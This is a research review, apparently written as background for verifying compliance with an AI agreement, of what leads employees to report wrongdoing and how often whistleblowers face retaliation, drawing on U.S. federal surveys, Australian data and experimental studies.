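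In both the large survey and the experiment, good examples set by supervisors and co-workers seemed to encourage reporting by reducing fear. To measure fear, the survey asked whether people expected management to see them as troublemakers or co-workers to see them as snitches, so it captured worry about reputation more than worry about dismissal. The survey results don't fit the theory perfectly. The estimated effect of a supervisor's example on reporting, through reduced fear, was larger among employees with less ethical co-workers, and the theory predicted the opposite.

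The experiment also measured how futile participants thought reporting would be, and found that this did not explain the result. This is only weak evidence that futility is unimportant, because the report would go to the experimenter, and nothing the leader or teammates said gave participants much idea of what the experimenter would do with it.

A supervisor can be ethical without being supportive. Mayer and colleagues point out that in Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran's meta-analysis, support from a supervisor correlated at 0.28 with intentions to report but at −0.12 with actual reporting. The negative correlation may arise because employees want to protect a boss who has been kind to them, or because bosses became less kind to employees who reported.

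In the 2010 federal survey, Dungan and colleagues found that each extra point witnesses gave their agency on a five-point scale of how fairly it treated people went with 13 per cent higher odds of having reported. Satisfaction with supervisors and managers made no detectable difference. Whistleblowers who thought their agency fair were also more likely to have used only internal channels. A fair workplace may therefore produce more reports, with a smaller share going to an outside inspector.

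### Loyalty against fairness

Loyalty means giving special weight to the interests of a person or group out of attachment to them. Someone can be loyal to a workplace with a terrible climate. *Whistleblowing and Freedom of Expression in Working Life* (Lewis, Trygstad and Vandekerckhove, 2026) notes that employees may be loyal to an employer, to colleagues, to a profession, to customers or to society. A loyal accountant who discovers a fraud might therefore hide it to protect her colleagues or report it to protect the firm.

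Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, proposed that the decision to report wrongdoing depends on how people weigh loyalty against fairness, which requires treating everyone the same. They asked 83 people how likely they would be to report seven offences, from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to fatally stabbing a shopkeeper. People who ranked fairness above loyalty were more willing to report (a correlation of 0.28). Neither the fairness score nor the loyalty score significantly predicted the answers on its own, so how people rank the two values seems to matter more than how strongly they hold either.

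Waytz and colleagues then tried to change that priority. They had 142 people write short essays arguing either that being just matters more than being loyal or the opposite. Those who argued for justice were then more willing to report wrongdoing than those who argued for loyalty, by 0.47 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). The difference was 0.36 in a repeat with 151 people, which presented the essays and the questions about reporting as separate studies. In both experiments, the essays affected willingness to report friends and relatives but hardly affected willingness to report strangers.

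In another of their experiments, which came closer to real behaviour, 157 online workers wrote about either fairness or loyalty among such workers, then saw a careless piece of work supposedly by another worker. Those who had written about fairness were more inclined to say that this person had broken the rules and that the researchers should block them from future studies. The difference was 0.37 standard deviations, so about 64 per cent of the fairness group would score above the loyalty group's average, compared with 50 per cent if the essays had no effect. But the participants had no ties to the careless worker and nothing to lose, so the result is a poor guide to how people behave in a team that has worked together for years.

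People also cite fairness and loyalty when they explain their past decisions. Waytz and colleagues asked 135 people to recall either reporting someone they knew or choosing not to. They cited fairness for 72 per cent of the decisions to report and 5 per cent of the decisions to stay silent, and loyalty for 23 per cent and 49 per cent respectively. Some people probably cited loyalty when they had stayed silent out of fear, since loyalty is the more flattering reason.

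Dungan and colleagues looked for the same trade-off among federal employees who had witnessed wrongdoing, comparing the 57 per cent who had reported it with those who had told nobody. Their loyalty scale measured how far worries such as getting someone into trouble, harming the agency's reputation or seeming disloyal would affect a decision to report. Their scale of concern for others covered commitment to public service and readiness to stand up for other people's rights. They put both scales into one analysis with twelve others, including fear of reprisal and job satisfaction.

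| One point higher on the scale | Change in the odds of having reported | Chance of having reported, starting from the group's 57% |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty (four-point scale) | 12% lower | About 54% |
| Concern for others (five-point scale) | 32% higher | About 64% |

Concern for others was the strongest of the 14 predictors and remained significant when Dungan and colleagues controlled for the frequency and cost of the wrongdoing, while the loyalty result became only marginally significant. Yet loyalty was the strongest predictor of what the same witnesses said they would do in future, so it may be another factor whose effect is exaggerated in studies of intentions. The loyalty scale also mixes affection with self-protection, because an employee may worry about her co-workers' reactions out of fondness or fear.

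Witnesses could have adjusted their stated values to justify what they had already done. To reduce this problem, Dungan and colleagues asked 150 online workers about their values and workplaces before revealing that the survey concerned whistleblowing. Of 14 measures, only loyalty and concern for others significantly predicted willingness to report. Yet when asked what would influence people at their organisation, the workers ranked concern for others ninth and loyalty eleventh.

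### Commitment to a mission

Suppose a nurse joined a vaccination charity because she believes in its work. Her commitment gives her a reason to report the director if she discovers that he is stealing the vaccine money. But it also gives her a reason to say nothing if her colleagues exaggerate the number of children they have vaccinated so that donors keep giving, because a scandal could close the clinics.

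Some evidence suggests that commitment encourages reporting. In Hirschman's theory, loyal members of a failing organisation are more likely to speak up and less likely to leave. Lewis and colleagues note that employees who report often expect management to appreciate it, which suggests that many of them mean to help. In an experiment that Dungan and colleagues describe, Hildreth et al. (2016) found that reminding people of loyalty to their group made them more willing to report unethical behaviour, whereas the essays on loyalty had the opposite effect. A higher score on the federal scale of concern for others was also associated with more reporting. That scale included caring about public service and being prepared to make enormous sacrifices "for the good of the agency", which for a civil servant is close to commitment to a mission.

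The evidence on the other side comes mainly from research on unethical pro-organisational behaviour, which means breaking ethical standards or the law to benefit one's organisation. For example, Volkswagen employees manipulated emissions data to protect the company's market position. *The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees’ Unethical Pro-Organizational Behaviour* (Harun and Taib, 2026) cites earlier studies in which employees who identified strongly with their organisation and its mission were more likely to justify such acts as necessary.

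Harun and Taib's own meta-analysis pooled 20 results from 12 publications, covering 6,892 people, and found a correlation of 0.275 between unethical leadership and employees' unethical acts on the organisation's behalf. That accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in such acts. The individual results differed far more than chance would explain, partly because the studies counted everything from authoritarian management to perfectionism as unethical leadership. Small studies tended to show larger effects, a sign that weaker results may have gone unpublished. Harun and Taib also removed one result that showed a strong relationship in the opposite direction, which raised the average.

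Someone willing to falsify a test for the organisation's sake would presumably also keep quiet about a colleague who did it. This is an inference, because the meta-analysis covers only whether people commit wrongs, not whether they report them. The two bodies of evidence are consistent if commitment makes people more willing to report a wrong that damages the mission and less willing to report one that serves it. A study could test this directly by presenting both kinds of wrong to the same committed employees.

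By this reasoning, employees' commitment would mostly protect a covert AI programme, because breaking the agreement would be the programme's mission. An engineer who joined to make AI safe for everyone might still see the secrecy as a betrayal. Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowing often involves choosing between a narrow loyalty and a wider one, and that reminding employees of the larger groups they belong to may remove some of the psychological barriers to reporting.

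### Closeness to the wrongdoer

Loyalty to a particular person can also keep a witness quiet, though earlier research seemed to show the reverse. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that people were more willing to report a wrongdoer they were close to. Batolas and colleagues suspected that this result mixed up friendship with closeness in rank, so they pooled 22 experiments, with 4,316 participants, that had randomly varied one or the other.

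| The wrongdoer is | Effect on willingness to report, in standard deviations | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Personally closer to the witness, such as a friend or a likeable colleague | −0.46 | 3,028 |
| Closer in rank, such as a peer instead of a superior | +0.34 | 1,378 |

People are therefore most willing to report someone of their own rank whom they don't much like. Friends at work often hold similar ranks, so the two effects can largely cancel out. If the effects add up, people would be only 0.12 standard deviations less willing to report a friend of equal rank than a superior who is not a friend. Batolas and colleagues could not check this, because the experiments did not vary friendship and rank together.

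The effect of rank was consistent across studies, while the effect of friendship varied a lot. Batolas and colleagues expected friendship to matter more in countries that put more emphasis on the group, but they found no sign that culture made a difference. All the experiments measured intentions. In 2010 data on federal employees who had actually witnessed wrongdoing, members of close-knit teams were less likely to report one of their own and more likely to report an outsider, perhaps because they expected their colleagues to back them.

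In a small secret project, the people responsible for the breach would be the witness's superiors, and after a few years some might also be friends. Both relationships would make the witness less likely to report it.

### When everyone knows

The bystander effect is the tendency of each person to be less likely to help when more people are present. In experiments in the 1960s, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people were slower to report an emergency if they believed that more others were observing it, as FORRT's *Bystander Effect* explains. One reason is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because somebody else could. These experiments are better evidence than the famous story behind the effect, a 1964 *New York Times* report that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese and done nothing. The newspaper admitted in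 2016 that it had grossly exaggerated the number of witnesses and what they had perceived, according to Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior*.

Suppose six technicians all know that their manager signs off safety checks that nobody has done. One of them has lunch with the site director every week, and the other five assume that she has mentioned it. Because the problem is so obvious, she assumes that somebody has used the hotline, and a year later nobody has reported it.

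*The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) also found that, among 132 employees of a large American electronics company, those who thought a problem was an open secret were less willing to raise it. According to the University of Maryland's business school (Maryland Smith, 2019), experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults gave the same result, which held after the researchers allowed for whether people felt safe speaking up and thought it would make a difference. Diffusion of responsibility therefore seems to discourage people from speaking up independently of fear and futility. Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest where a person's peers get on well with managers.

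Their research covered workplace problems in general. *Reporting Fraud* describes an experiment in which managers were more likely to report fraud if they alone knew about it than if others also knew, but only when the evidence was strong. Feeling personally responsible explained the difference. This is awkward for a verifier, who would like to receive clear proof that a whole team has seen.

Evidence from people who had seen real wrongdoing is thinner. In Miceli, Near and Schwenk's study, auditing directors were more willing to report outside their organisation when few others had seen the wrongdoing, which is consistent with a bystander effect. *The Motivations of Anonymous Whistle-Blowers* tested a model based on Latané and Darley's work using survey answers from 8,500 federal employees. Its results suggest that witnesses' decisions to stay anonymous are related to their choice between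 internal and external channels. They don't show whether each witness is less likely to report when there are more witnesses.

Even if each witness is less likely to report when others are present, a larger group might still be more likely to produce at least one report. If a lone witness has a 40 per cent chance of reporting, and each of ten witnesses has only a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of the ten reports is 65 per cent. This assumes that the witnesses decide independently.

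The volunteer's dilemma, a model from game theory, leads to a less hopeful conclusion. Suppose that each technician would value an end to the false safety checks at 100 points, that one report is enough to end them, and that anyone who reports loses 30 points. A lone witness would report, because 100 is more than 30. With several witnesses, each would prefer that somebody else did it. If they can't coordinate and all reason in the same way, each reports with a probability that makes reporting and waiting equally attractive. Reporting is worth 70 points for certain, so waiting must also be worth 70 on average, which means a 30 per cent chance that all the others stay silent.

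| Number of witnesses | Chance that a given witness reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 9% |
| 6 | 21% | 24% |
| 20 | 6% | 28% |

Real witnesses don't calculate like this, and some would report regardless of what the others did. Still, the model shows how a group in which everyone wants the wrong to stop can be less likely to report it than one person alone. This result depends on the assumption that a second report adds nothing. If an inspector needs several accounts to corroborate one another, telling staff so would give each witness a reason to come forward even if a colleague already had.

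## Fear of retaliation and how often retaliation happens

Witnesses in the volunteer's dilemma know how much they will lose by reporting, but real witnesses have to guess. Even afterwards, they and their employer may disagree about whether anybody retaliated. Suppose a hospital pharmacist sees a manager altering the stock records. She fears that he will ruin her career if she reports it, but she does so anyway. Three months later she gets a poor appraisal and takes it as punishment. A tribunal hears that two other managers had criticised her work before the report, and decides that she would have had the same appraisal regardless.

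An employee's fear of retaliation, the retaliation she perceives and the retaliation a tribunal would find are separate things, and surveys of employees measure only the first two. Employees can perceive retaliation that didn't happen, and they can also miss retaliation that did. For example, a worker might never learn that a manager removed him from a promotion list because he complained.

Tribunals define retaliation more narrowly than employees do. American law forbids managers to punish federal whistleblowers through a "personnel action", such as a transfer, a dismissal or an order to undergo psychiatric testing. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board points out that other kinds of unpleasantness are legal. Few cases reach a tribunal. Of the federal employees who perceived a reprisal or a threat of one in 2010, 26 per cent did nothing about it, 9 per cent complained to the Office of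 Special Counsel, which investigates such cases, and 4 per cent filed an action with the Board. A count of tribunal findings would therefore leave out most of what whistleblowers perceive as retaliation, whether or not they are right about the motive.

### Forms of retaliation

Formal retaliation is an official decision about someone's job, such as a demotion. Informal retaliation includes shunning, insults and being assigned pointless tasks. Legal retaliation uses the courts, for example when an employer sues a whistleblower for breach of confidentiality. Exclusion from an industry happens when other employers hear about the report and refuse to hire the person who made it. A survey of one employer's current staff can't detect this last form, because the people affected no longer work there.

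In 2010 about 400 federal employees told the Board that management had retaliated or threatened to retaliate against them in the past 12 months for reporting something. They then marked on a list which kinds of retaliation they had experienced or been threatened with.

| Form of reprisal experienced | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Shunning by co-workers or managers | 48.8% | 63.5% |
| Verbal harassment or intimidation | 47.6% | 54.3% |
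| Poor appraisal | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| Denial of an award | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| Less desirable or less important duties | 36.1% | 45.9% |
| Denial of a promotion | 18.5% | 38.9% |
| Demotion | 3.1% | 14.8% |
| Suspension | 2.5% | 14.7% |
| Dismissal | 0.7% | 8.9% |

The two most common forms of retaliation in 2010 were informal, and a whistleblower would struggle to take either to a tribunal. Adding up all 14 forms on the list shows that the average victim ticked about three in 1992 and between four and five in 2010. With only 400 people, the margin of error is five percentage points, but several of the increases are much larger than that.

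The figure for dismissal puzzled the Board, because people who had lost a federal job were in the sample only if their agency took them back or they found another federal post. The true rate could be much higher. Suppose an agency dismisses 10 of 100 whistleblowers and later reinstates two. A survey of current staff could reach 92 of the 100, and only two of those, or about 2 per cent, would report a dismissal. The survey would also miss whistleblowers who resigned under pressure.

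### What happened to federal whistleblowers

In the 2010 survey, only 42.5 per cent of those who had reported wrongdoing said that others had identified them as the source. The Board asked this group what happened to them as a result, and they could tick more than one answer.

| Result | Share of identified reporters | People out of 100 reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.0% | 19 |
| Supervisor was unhappy with them | 28.6% | 12 |
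| Someone above the supervisor was unhappy with them | 28.0% | 12 |
| Actual reprisal | 21.6% | 9 |
| Co-workers were unhappy with them | 17.6% | 7 |
| Threat of reprisal | 13.3% | 6 |
| Credit from management | 7.1% | 3 |

About 9 in 100 reporters perceived an actual reprisal, compared with about 22 in 100 of those whose identity became known. The lower figure includes people who told only a friend or relative, because the survey counts them as reporters, and they ran almost no risk. The higher figure is more relevant to an employee who plans to sign her name to a complaint.

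The Board's best-known figure is higher still, at about 36 per cent, almost exactly the same as in 1992. It is the share of identified reporters who said, in answer to a separate question, that they had experienced "some type of reprisal or threat of reprisal by management" in the past 12 months. Most of the gap between 22 and 36 per cent arises because this question includes threats. Threats don't explain all of it, because the shares who ticked "threat" and "actual reprisal" in the table add up to only 34.9 per cent, and to less if anyone ticked both. The rest of the gap may be chance. It may also come from people who suffered reprisals in 2010 for earlier reports, because the question's 12-month limit applies to the reprisal and not to the report.

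A survey that looks back over one year can also miss retaliation that happens after the survey. According to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023), the organisation's earlier research found that the first acts of retaliation come within three weeks of a report, and that further acts usually follow over the next 12 months or longer. Someone who reported a month before the survey might not yet have experienced the worst of the retaliation.

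These rates also describe people who decided reporting was worth the risk. Witnesses with vindictive bosses had more reason to keep quiet, and they might have fared worse if they had reported. The Board asked inspectors general what they would advise someone they deeply cared about who was considering a disclosure to an office like theirs. Many would encourage it, but most added a warning about the possible consequences, especially retaliation.

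### Federal figures since 2010

The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board has since tracked retaliation by asking all staff whether, in the past two years, an official in their work unit had punished or threatened someone for whistleblowing. Excluding people who said they did not know, the share who said they had suffered or seen this was 8.1 per cent in 2010, 14.3 per cent in 2016 and 6.5 per cent in 2021, according to the Board's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023).

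These figures can't be compared with the 36 per cent, because most respondents had never reported anything. One reprisal can also be counted many times if a whole office sees it. In 2010, about 400 people, only about 1 per cent of all respondents, said they had personally suffered a reprisal or threat that year.

The rise and fall may have little to do with whistleblowers. Employees also noticed more discrimination and nepotism in 2016, and less of both in 2021. The response rate fell from 58 per cent in 2010 to 39 and then 33 per cent, so the mix of people answering may have changed. During the pandemic, up to 59 per cent of federal employees worked from home every day, which must have made it harder to see how managers treated colleagues. But complaints to the Office of Special Counsel about all prohibited personnel practices also rose and then fell, from 2,431 in the 2010 financial year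 to 4,111 in 2016 and 2,829 in 2020. This suggests that the surveys recorded a real change in how employees thought managers were behaving.

The 2021 figure of 6.5 per cent also comes from data that the Board has since replaced. It issued a new public version in September 2025 because the analysts who prepared the original had left and the detailed record of their work was no longer available. *2021 Merit Principles Survey Design and Methodology* (2025) explains that the Board cleaned the answers again, calculated new weights and ended up with 690 fewer responses out of about 33,000. Losing 2 per cent of the responses probably made little difference to the retaliation rate, though the new weights could have moved it more. The Board announced in its *Notice Regarding* (2025) that it would not update the 2023 report, which contains the 6.5 per cent figure.

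### Why published rates differ so much

Outside the federal government, the published rates are often far higher. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative surveyed 75,495 employees in 42 countries between August 2022 and January 2023. In the median country, 46 per cent of those who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation after some or every report. Someone who made five reports and experienced retaliation after one therefore counts the same as someone who experienced it after every report.

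Dyck, Morse and Zingales found an even higher rate in their study of large American corporate frauds. *Predicting Whistleblowing Intention* (Odri, Volarov and colleagues, 2025) cites their finding that whistleblowers reported retaliation in 82 per cent of the cases in which they were not anonymous. Employees exposed only about 26 of the frauds, so the percentage is based on very few people, all of whom had revealed something that could cost their company a fortune.

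Lower rates usually come from counting a wider group. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 16 per cent of employees said they had faced retaliation or seen someone suffer for reporting misconduct. Among board members, who presumably hear about more cases, the figure was about 40 per cent.

| Source | Rate | People counted | What they described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | 82% | Named whistleblowers in large frauds | Any retaliation |
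| Ethics & Compliance Initiative | 46% | Employees who had reported misconduct | Retaliation after some or every report |
| U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | 36% | Identified reporters | Reprisal or threat |
| U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | 22% | Identified reporters | Actual reprisal |
| EY | 16% | Employees | Retaliation suffered or seen |
| U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | 9% | All reporters | Actual reprisal |
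| U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 2021 | 6.5% | All staff able to judge | Retaliation suffered or seen |

The same events can produce several of these numbers. In the imaginary agency of 1,000 people, 72 tell someone about wrongdoing, others identify 31 of them as the source, and 7 suffer an actual reprisal. Those seven are 0.7 per cent of the staff, about 10 per cent of the reporters and about 23 per cent of the identified reporters. The last two figures are slightly above the survey's 9 and 22 per cent because the example rounds to whole people. If nine colleagues notice each case, 7 per cent of the staff will say they have suffered or seen a reprisal.

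Changes over time are hard to interpret for similar reasons. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), 44 per cent of American employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, compared with 22 per cent in 2013. Retaliation may have become more common, but a doubling in so short a time is suspicious, and the organisation acknowledges that its method of collecting data changed as it hired different firms to do it. It also changed its questions about retaliation in the two latest rounds, so the 46 per cent figure can't be used to extend the earlier trend.

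The rates of 22 per cent and above are the relevant ones for an engineer whose name would become known. Her risk within that range depends largely on what she reports and whom it threatens.

### How common fear is

A third of American workers fear negative consequences if they report misconduct, according to *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), a press release by the law firm Outten & Golden about a poll of more than 1,000 people. The firm also cites a survey by the ethics company Ethisphere in which 59 per cent of the people who would not report misconduct gave fear of retaliation as a reason. Outten & Golden represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in publicising such figures. Littler, another employment-law firm, writes that the most recent global surveys all show fear increasing.

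Few federal employees in the United States now seem confident that they can report wrongdoing safely. In August 2025 the government's personnel office cancelled its annual staff survey, and the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service ran its own between 10 November and 19 December. In that survey, 22.5 per cent of respondents were confident that they could report a suspected breach of the law or the rules without being punished. Some of the others may have been unsure rather than afraid.

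The Partnership for Public Service warns that its results are not directly comparable with the government's earlier ones. It had no staff lists to draw a random sample from, so it opened the survey to everyone, and the 11,083 people who replied are about half of 1 per cent of the workforce. Angry employees were probably more likely to take part, and weighting the answers can't fully correct for that. In the Board's 2010 survey, 42 per cent felt they could disclose wrongdoing without worrying that it would make their lives harder. The questions differ, but a large fall since then is easy to believe after a year of mass job cuts and the dismissal of about 17 inspectors general.

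### Whether fear silences people or changes how they report

The evidence that fear keeps real witnesses quiet is fairly weak. Frightened employees in Oelrich's survey were less likely to have reported a suspected crime, but Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found no clear link between the threat of retaliation and actual reporting. This may be because threats silence some witnesses, while others are threatened because they reported. A survey taken afterwards would count both groups as threatened, which would hide the effect of fear on the first group.

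Scenario studies avoid that problem, and some suggest that fear affects internal and external reporting differently. Odri and colleagues asked 220 people in Serbia, recruited mainly through social media, how hard they would try to report wrongdoing through each kind of channel. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and several attitudes, an increase of one standard deviation in fear went with a fall of 0.27 standard deviations in willingness to report internally and a rise of 0.16 in willingness to report externally. Employees who expect their boss to bury a complaint and punish them may well prefer to report to an outside body such as the police.

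A verifier shouldn't count on this, because the link between fear and external reporting was weak. Fear and all the other factors together explained only 7 per cent of the differences in willingness to report externally. That willingness could also be the cause of the fear, since people who are ready to call the police may expect a harsher response than those who would tell a manager. Odri and colleagues cite one earlier study that also found fearful people more willing to report externally, and two that found them less willing. On average, the Serbian respondents still preferred to report internally.

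There is better evidence that frightened people hide their names. In 2010, 80 per cent of federal employees said that being able to report without disclosing their identity would be important or very important to them. The share of people who reported wrongdoing without being identified as the source has risen in every federal survey.

| Year | Reporters whom nobody identified |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 24% |
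| 1983 | 41% |
| 1992 | 47% |
| 2010 | 57.5% |

Part of the increase after 1983 must come from the broader definition of reporting, since an employee who complains only to her husband is unlikely to be identified. The definition does not explain the rise between 1980 and 1983, which came just as more silent witnesses began to cite the risk of reporting. Concealment also seems to have protected reporters. Among identified reporters, the share who suffered actual reprisals rose from 18.7 per cent in 1992 to 21.6 per cent in 2010. Among all reporters, it fell from about 10 to about 9 per cent because fewer were identified.

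Anonymity protects whistleblowers poorly when few people know the secret. One inspector general told the Board that wrongdoers often work out from circumstantial evidence who reported them. Another suggested that a whistleblower write anonymously, include only details that several people know, and list possible witnesses, including herself. If investigators then interview her, she appears to be a witness in the official inquiry rather than the person who started it.

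A third inspector general advised people against anonymity if they had already complained to management or were among the few who had the information. The inspector general suggested that they let the office release their names, because they could then prove that their managers knew who had made the report, which makes a retaliation case easier to win. In a covert AI programme, the few people who knew the whole plan would be easy to trace, and this advice would help them only if a court were willing to hear the case.

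## Which whistleblowers are punished

There are two main explanations of why organisations punish some whistleblowers and not others. According to the power account, an organisation punishes people it can easily do without and spares those it depends on. This account draws on resource dependence theory, which says that people who control something an organisation needs have influence over it. According to the threat account, an organisation punishes people whose reports endanger something it relies on, such as a profitable practice or a powerful manager. The evidence since 1980 fits the threat account rather better, although *Why good guys finish last* (Sumanth, Mayer and Kay, 2011) noted that researchers had mostly explained retaliation by power and dependence.

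Suppose the only engineer who understands a dam's floodgates tells a regulator that the company faked its safety inspections. He is fairly safe on the power account, because the company can't run the dam without him. But he is in great danger on the threat account, because the regulator will believe him and the company could lose its licence. A temporary cleaner who reports that somebody is stealing cleaning supplies is in danger on the power account, because she is easy to replace, but fairly safe on the threat account, because nobody important has a reason to silence her.

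In many other cases the two accounts agree, which makes them hard to test against each other.

| Circumstance | Power account predicts | Threat account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The reporter is senior or hard to replace | Less retaliation | As much or more, because people will believe the report |
| The wrongdoer outranks the reporter | More | More |
| Managers support the reporter | Less | Less, because they don't feel threatened |
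| The wrong is serious | No clear difference | More |
| The report goes outside the organisation | No clear difference | More |

### The reporter's own position

An early study found the reverse of what the power account predicts. Parmerlee, Near and Jensen (1982), in *Correlates of Whistle-Blowers' Perceptions of Organizational Retaliation*, sent questionnaires to people who had filed complaints of unfair employment discrimination. Organisations were more likely to retaliate against complainants they valued for their age, experience or education, and also when a case lacked public support.

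Experienced employees may suffer more because of what they know. Edirisinghe and colleagues suggest that older whistleblowers have better access to information and so expose more serious wrongs. If that explains the harsher punishment, a study that compared older and younger employees who had reported the same wrong might find no difference in how they were treated. Everyone in the 1982 study had also complained about discrimination, so the result may not apply to people who report fraud.

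Later studies mostly found that the reporter's position made little difference to whether they were punished. *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* summarises a 1999 study of American federal employees, in which whistleblowers who suffered retaliation did not reliably differ from those who didn't in age, sex, race, pay or length of service. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) reports that a Norwegian study by Skivenes and Trygstad tested the power account and found little support for it.

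The best evidence for the power account applies only to men. For *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* (2008), Rehg, Miceli and colleagues surveyed a large American military base. Of its 9,900 military and civilian staff, 3,288 replied, and 37 per cent of those had seen wrongdoing in the past year, according to INFORMS, the society that publishes the journal. Women perceived more retaliation than men, and the circumstances associated with retaliation differed between men and women.

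| Linked to more retaliation | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of support from others | Yes | Yes |
| Low power of the whistleblower | Yes | No |
| Serious wrongdoing | No | Yes |
| Wrongdoing that affected the whistleblower directly | No | Yes |

The men's results seem to fit the power account, and the women's the threat account. The difference may arise because colleagues defer less to senior women than to senior men, or because the base had too few senior women for any protection to show up in the figures.

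Experiments by Kundro and Rothbard support the first explanation. Men in powerful positions who objected to unethical conduct faced less retaliation than other men, but power did not protect women, according to Forbes' *Female Whistleblowers Face More Retaliation* (2022). *Research Points to Gender Disparities in Whistleblower Retaliation* reports that when objectors presented their objection as concern for the company's interests, retaliation against women and people of average power fell enough that neither sex nor rank made a difference. This wording gave the objectors no extra power, so it probably worked by making them seem less threatening. However, the participants had no careers or profits to protect, and the same wording is unlikely to reassure a manager who is taking bribes.

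A whistleblower's job may also affect whether they are punished. In a survey of 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct, only about 8 per cent said they had suffered retaliation, according to *Whistle-blowers face retaliation*. The rate may be low because managers expect auditors to report problems, or because most of these cases involved waste, embezzlement and bribe-taking, which cost the company money.

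### What the report threatens

The most detailed analysis of who suffers retaliation comes from the Australian survey of public employees. In a chapter of *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector*, Brown and Olsen compared the 18 per cent of whistleblowers who said managers had treated them badly with those who said managers had treated them well or the same as before. They made the same comparison for treatment by co-workers, which 9 per cent described as bad. They left out people whose job was to report and people with purely personal grievances. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each circumstance changes the odds of bad treatment while holding the others constant.

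Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20 per cent risk means odds of 1 to 4, and an odds ratio of 4 would raise it to even odds, or 50 per cent.

| Circumstance | Odds ratio, managers | Odds ratio, co-workers |
|---|---|---|
| The case went outside the organisation | 4.65 | Not significant |
| Nothing improved after the report | 4.11 | 3.23 |
| The wrong was aimed at the reporter | 3.52 | Not significant |
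| The wrongdoer outranked the reporter | 2.72 | Not significant |
| More than one person was involved | Not significant | 2.77 |
| The reporter's work group had under 20 people | Not significant | 2.12 |
| The wrong was serious (rated 1 to 5) | 1.80 | 3.49 |
| The wrong was frequent (rated 1 to 5) | 1.48 | Not significant |

Brown and Olsen also tested the reporter's sex, age, salary, length of service and managerial status, but neither final model included any of them. The reporter's rank mattered only relative to the wrongdoer's. These results fit poorly with a simple version of the power account, in which a high salary or a management job should have helped the reporter.

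Each model uses data from fewer than 500 people, and the estimates are very uncertain. The true odds ratio for cases that went outside could plausibly be anywhere from 2.35 to 9.20. Brown and Olsen let a computer choose which circumstances to keep in the models, and they warn that another selection method might have kept different ones.

Seriousness probably matters more than you would expect from its place near the bottom of the managers' column. Its odds ratio appears to be for each point on the five-point scale, whereas most of the other circumstances are simply present or absent. If every point multiplies the odds of bad treatment by managers by 1.80, going from 1 (not at all serious) to 5 (extremely serious) multiplies them by about 10 (1.80⁴). By the same reasoning, the odds are nearly five times as high when the wrong happens all the time as when it happened once.

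The survey found more retaliation when the wrong was graver, although the researchers had thought co-workers might be more forgiving in such cases because they would agree that somebody had to report it. Presumably the wrongdoers had more to lose, but hindsight may also have inflated the ratings. Edirisinghe and colleagues also list several American studies in which retaliation was more extensive when the wrong was more serious or the wrongdoer more powerful.

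Strong evidence alone does not seem to protect a whistleblower. When Australian whistleblowers rated their reasons for reporting from 1 to 4, those whom managers later treated badly gave "I had evidence to support my report" an average of 3.32, compared with 2.91 among the rest. On the threat account, good evidence makes a report more dangerous to the people it accuses. But the regression suggests that whistleblowers fare much better when their report leads to an improvement. Evidence may therefore help mainly once somebody with authority has accepted it.

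Some of the people who saw no improvement may have called that disappointing outcome bad treatment. Brown and Olsen think this explains few cases, partly because disappointment with an investigation would not make anyone complain about their co-workers. They prefer the explanation that people feel free to mistreat a whistleblower whom nobody has vindicated.

Keeping a report confidential gave no clear protection either. Among whistleblowers whom both managers and co-workers treated well or the same, 83 per cent said that nobody or only a few people knew who had reported, compared with 63 per cent of those whom either group treated badly. But confidentiality was no longer a distinct factor once the model included the other circumstances. The few people who know a whistleblower's name usually include those with the most reason to retaliate. The survey of auditors also suggests that managers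 may be more likely to punish an anonymous reporter whose name later comes out than one who complained openly.

*An International Comparison of the Incidence of Public Sector Whistle-Blowing* (Miceli and Near, 2013) compared large surveys from Australia, Norway and the United States and found different predictors of retaliation in each. The differences may be partly cultural, but they may also arise because even a large survey contains few victims. *What Happens to Federal Employees Who Report Illegal or Wasteful Activities* reports that only 55 of the 4,897 respondents to the 1983 American federal survey said they had suffered an actual reprisal.

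### Support from managers

The most consistent finding is that whistleblowers whose managers don't support them suffer more retaliation. Near and Miceli found this in 1986 for both supervisors and top management, as Edirisinghe and colleagues note. It also appears in the 1999 federal study, where support from co-workers made no such difference. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran concluded from their meta-analysis that the whistleblower's situation at work might predict retaliation better than personal characteristics or the nature of the wrongdoing.

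The link between lack of support and retaliation is less informative than it sounds, because the two overlap. A supervisor who stops speaking to a whistleblower is both failing to support her and retaliating against her. When both measures come from the same questionnaire, they would be linked even if support did nothing to prevent punishment. A better test would be to ask employees about their managers' support before anyone reported wrongdoing.

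Less subjective measures of how managers handled a report support the same conclusion. Brown and Olsen looked at 410 people whose reports stayed inside the organisation and led to an improvement, this time including reports about personal grievances. Only 20 (5 per cent) said managers had treated them badly.

| Circumstance | Treated badly by managers |
|---|---|
| One report was enough | 2% |
| More than one report was needed | 9% |
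| The reporter knew of an investigation | 4% |
| No investigation, or none the reporter knew of | 19% |

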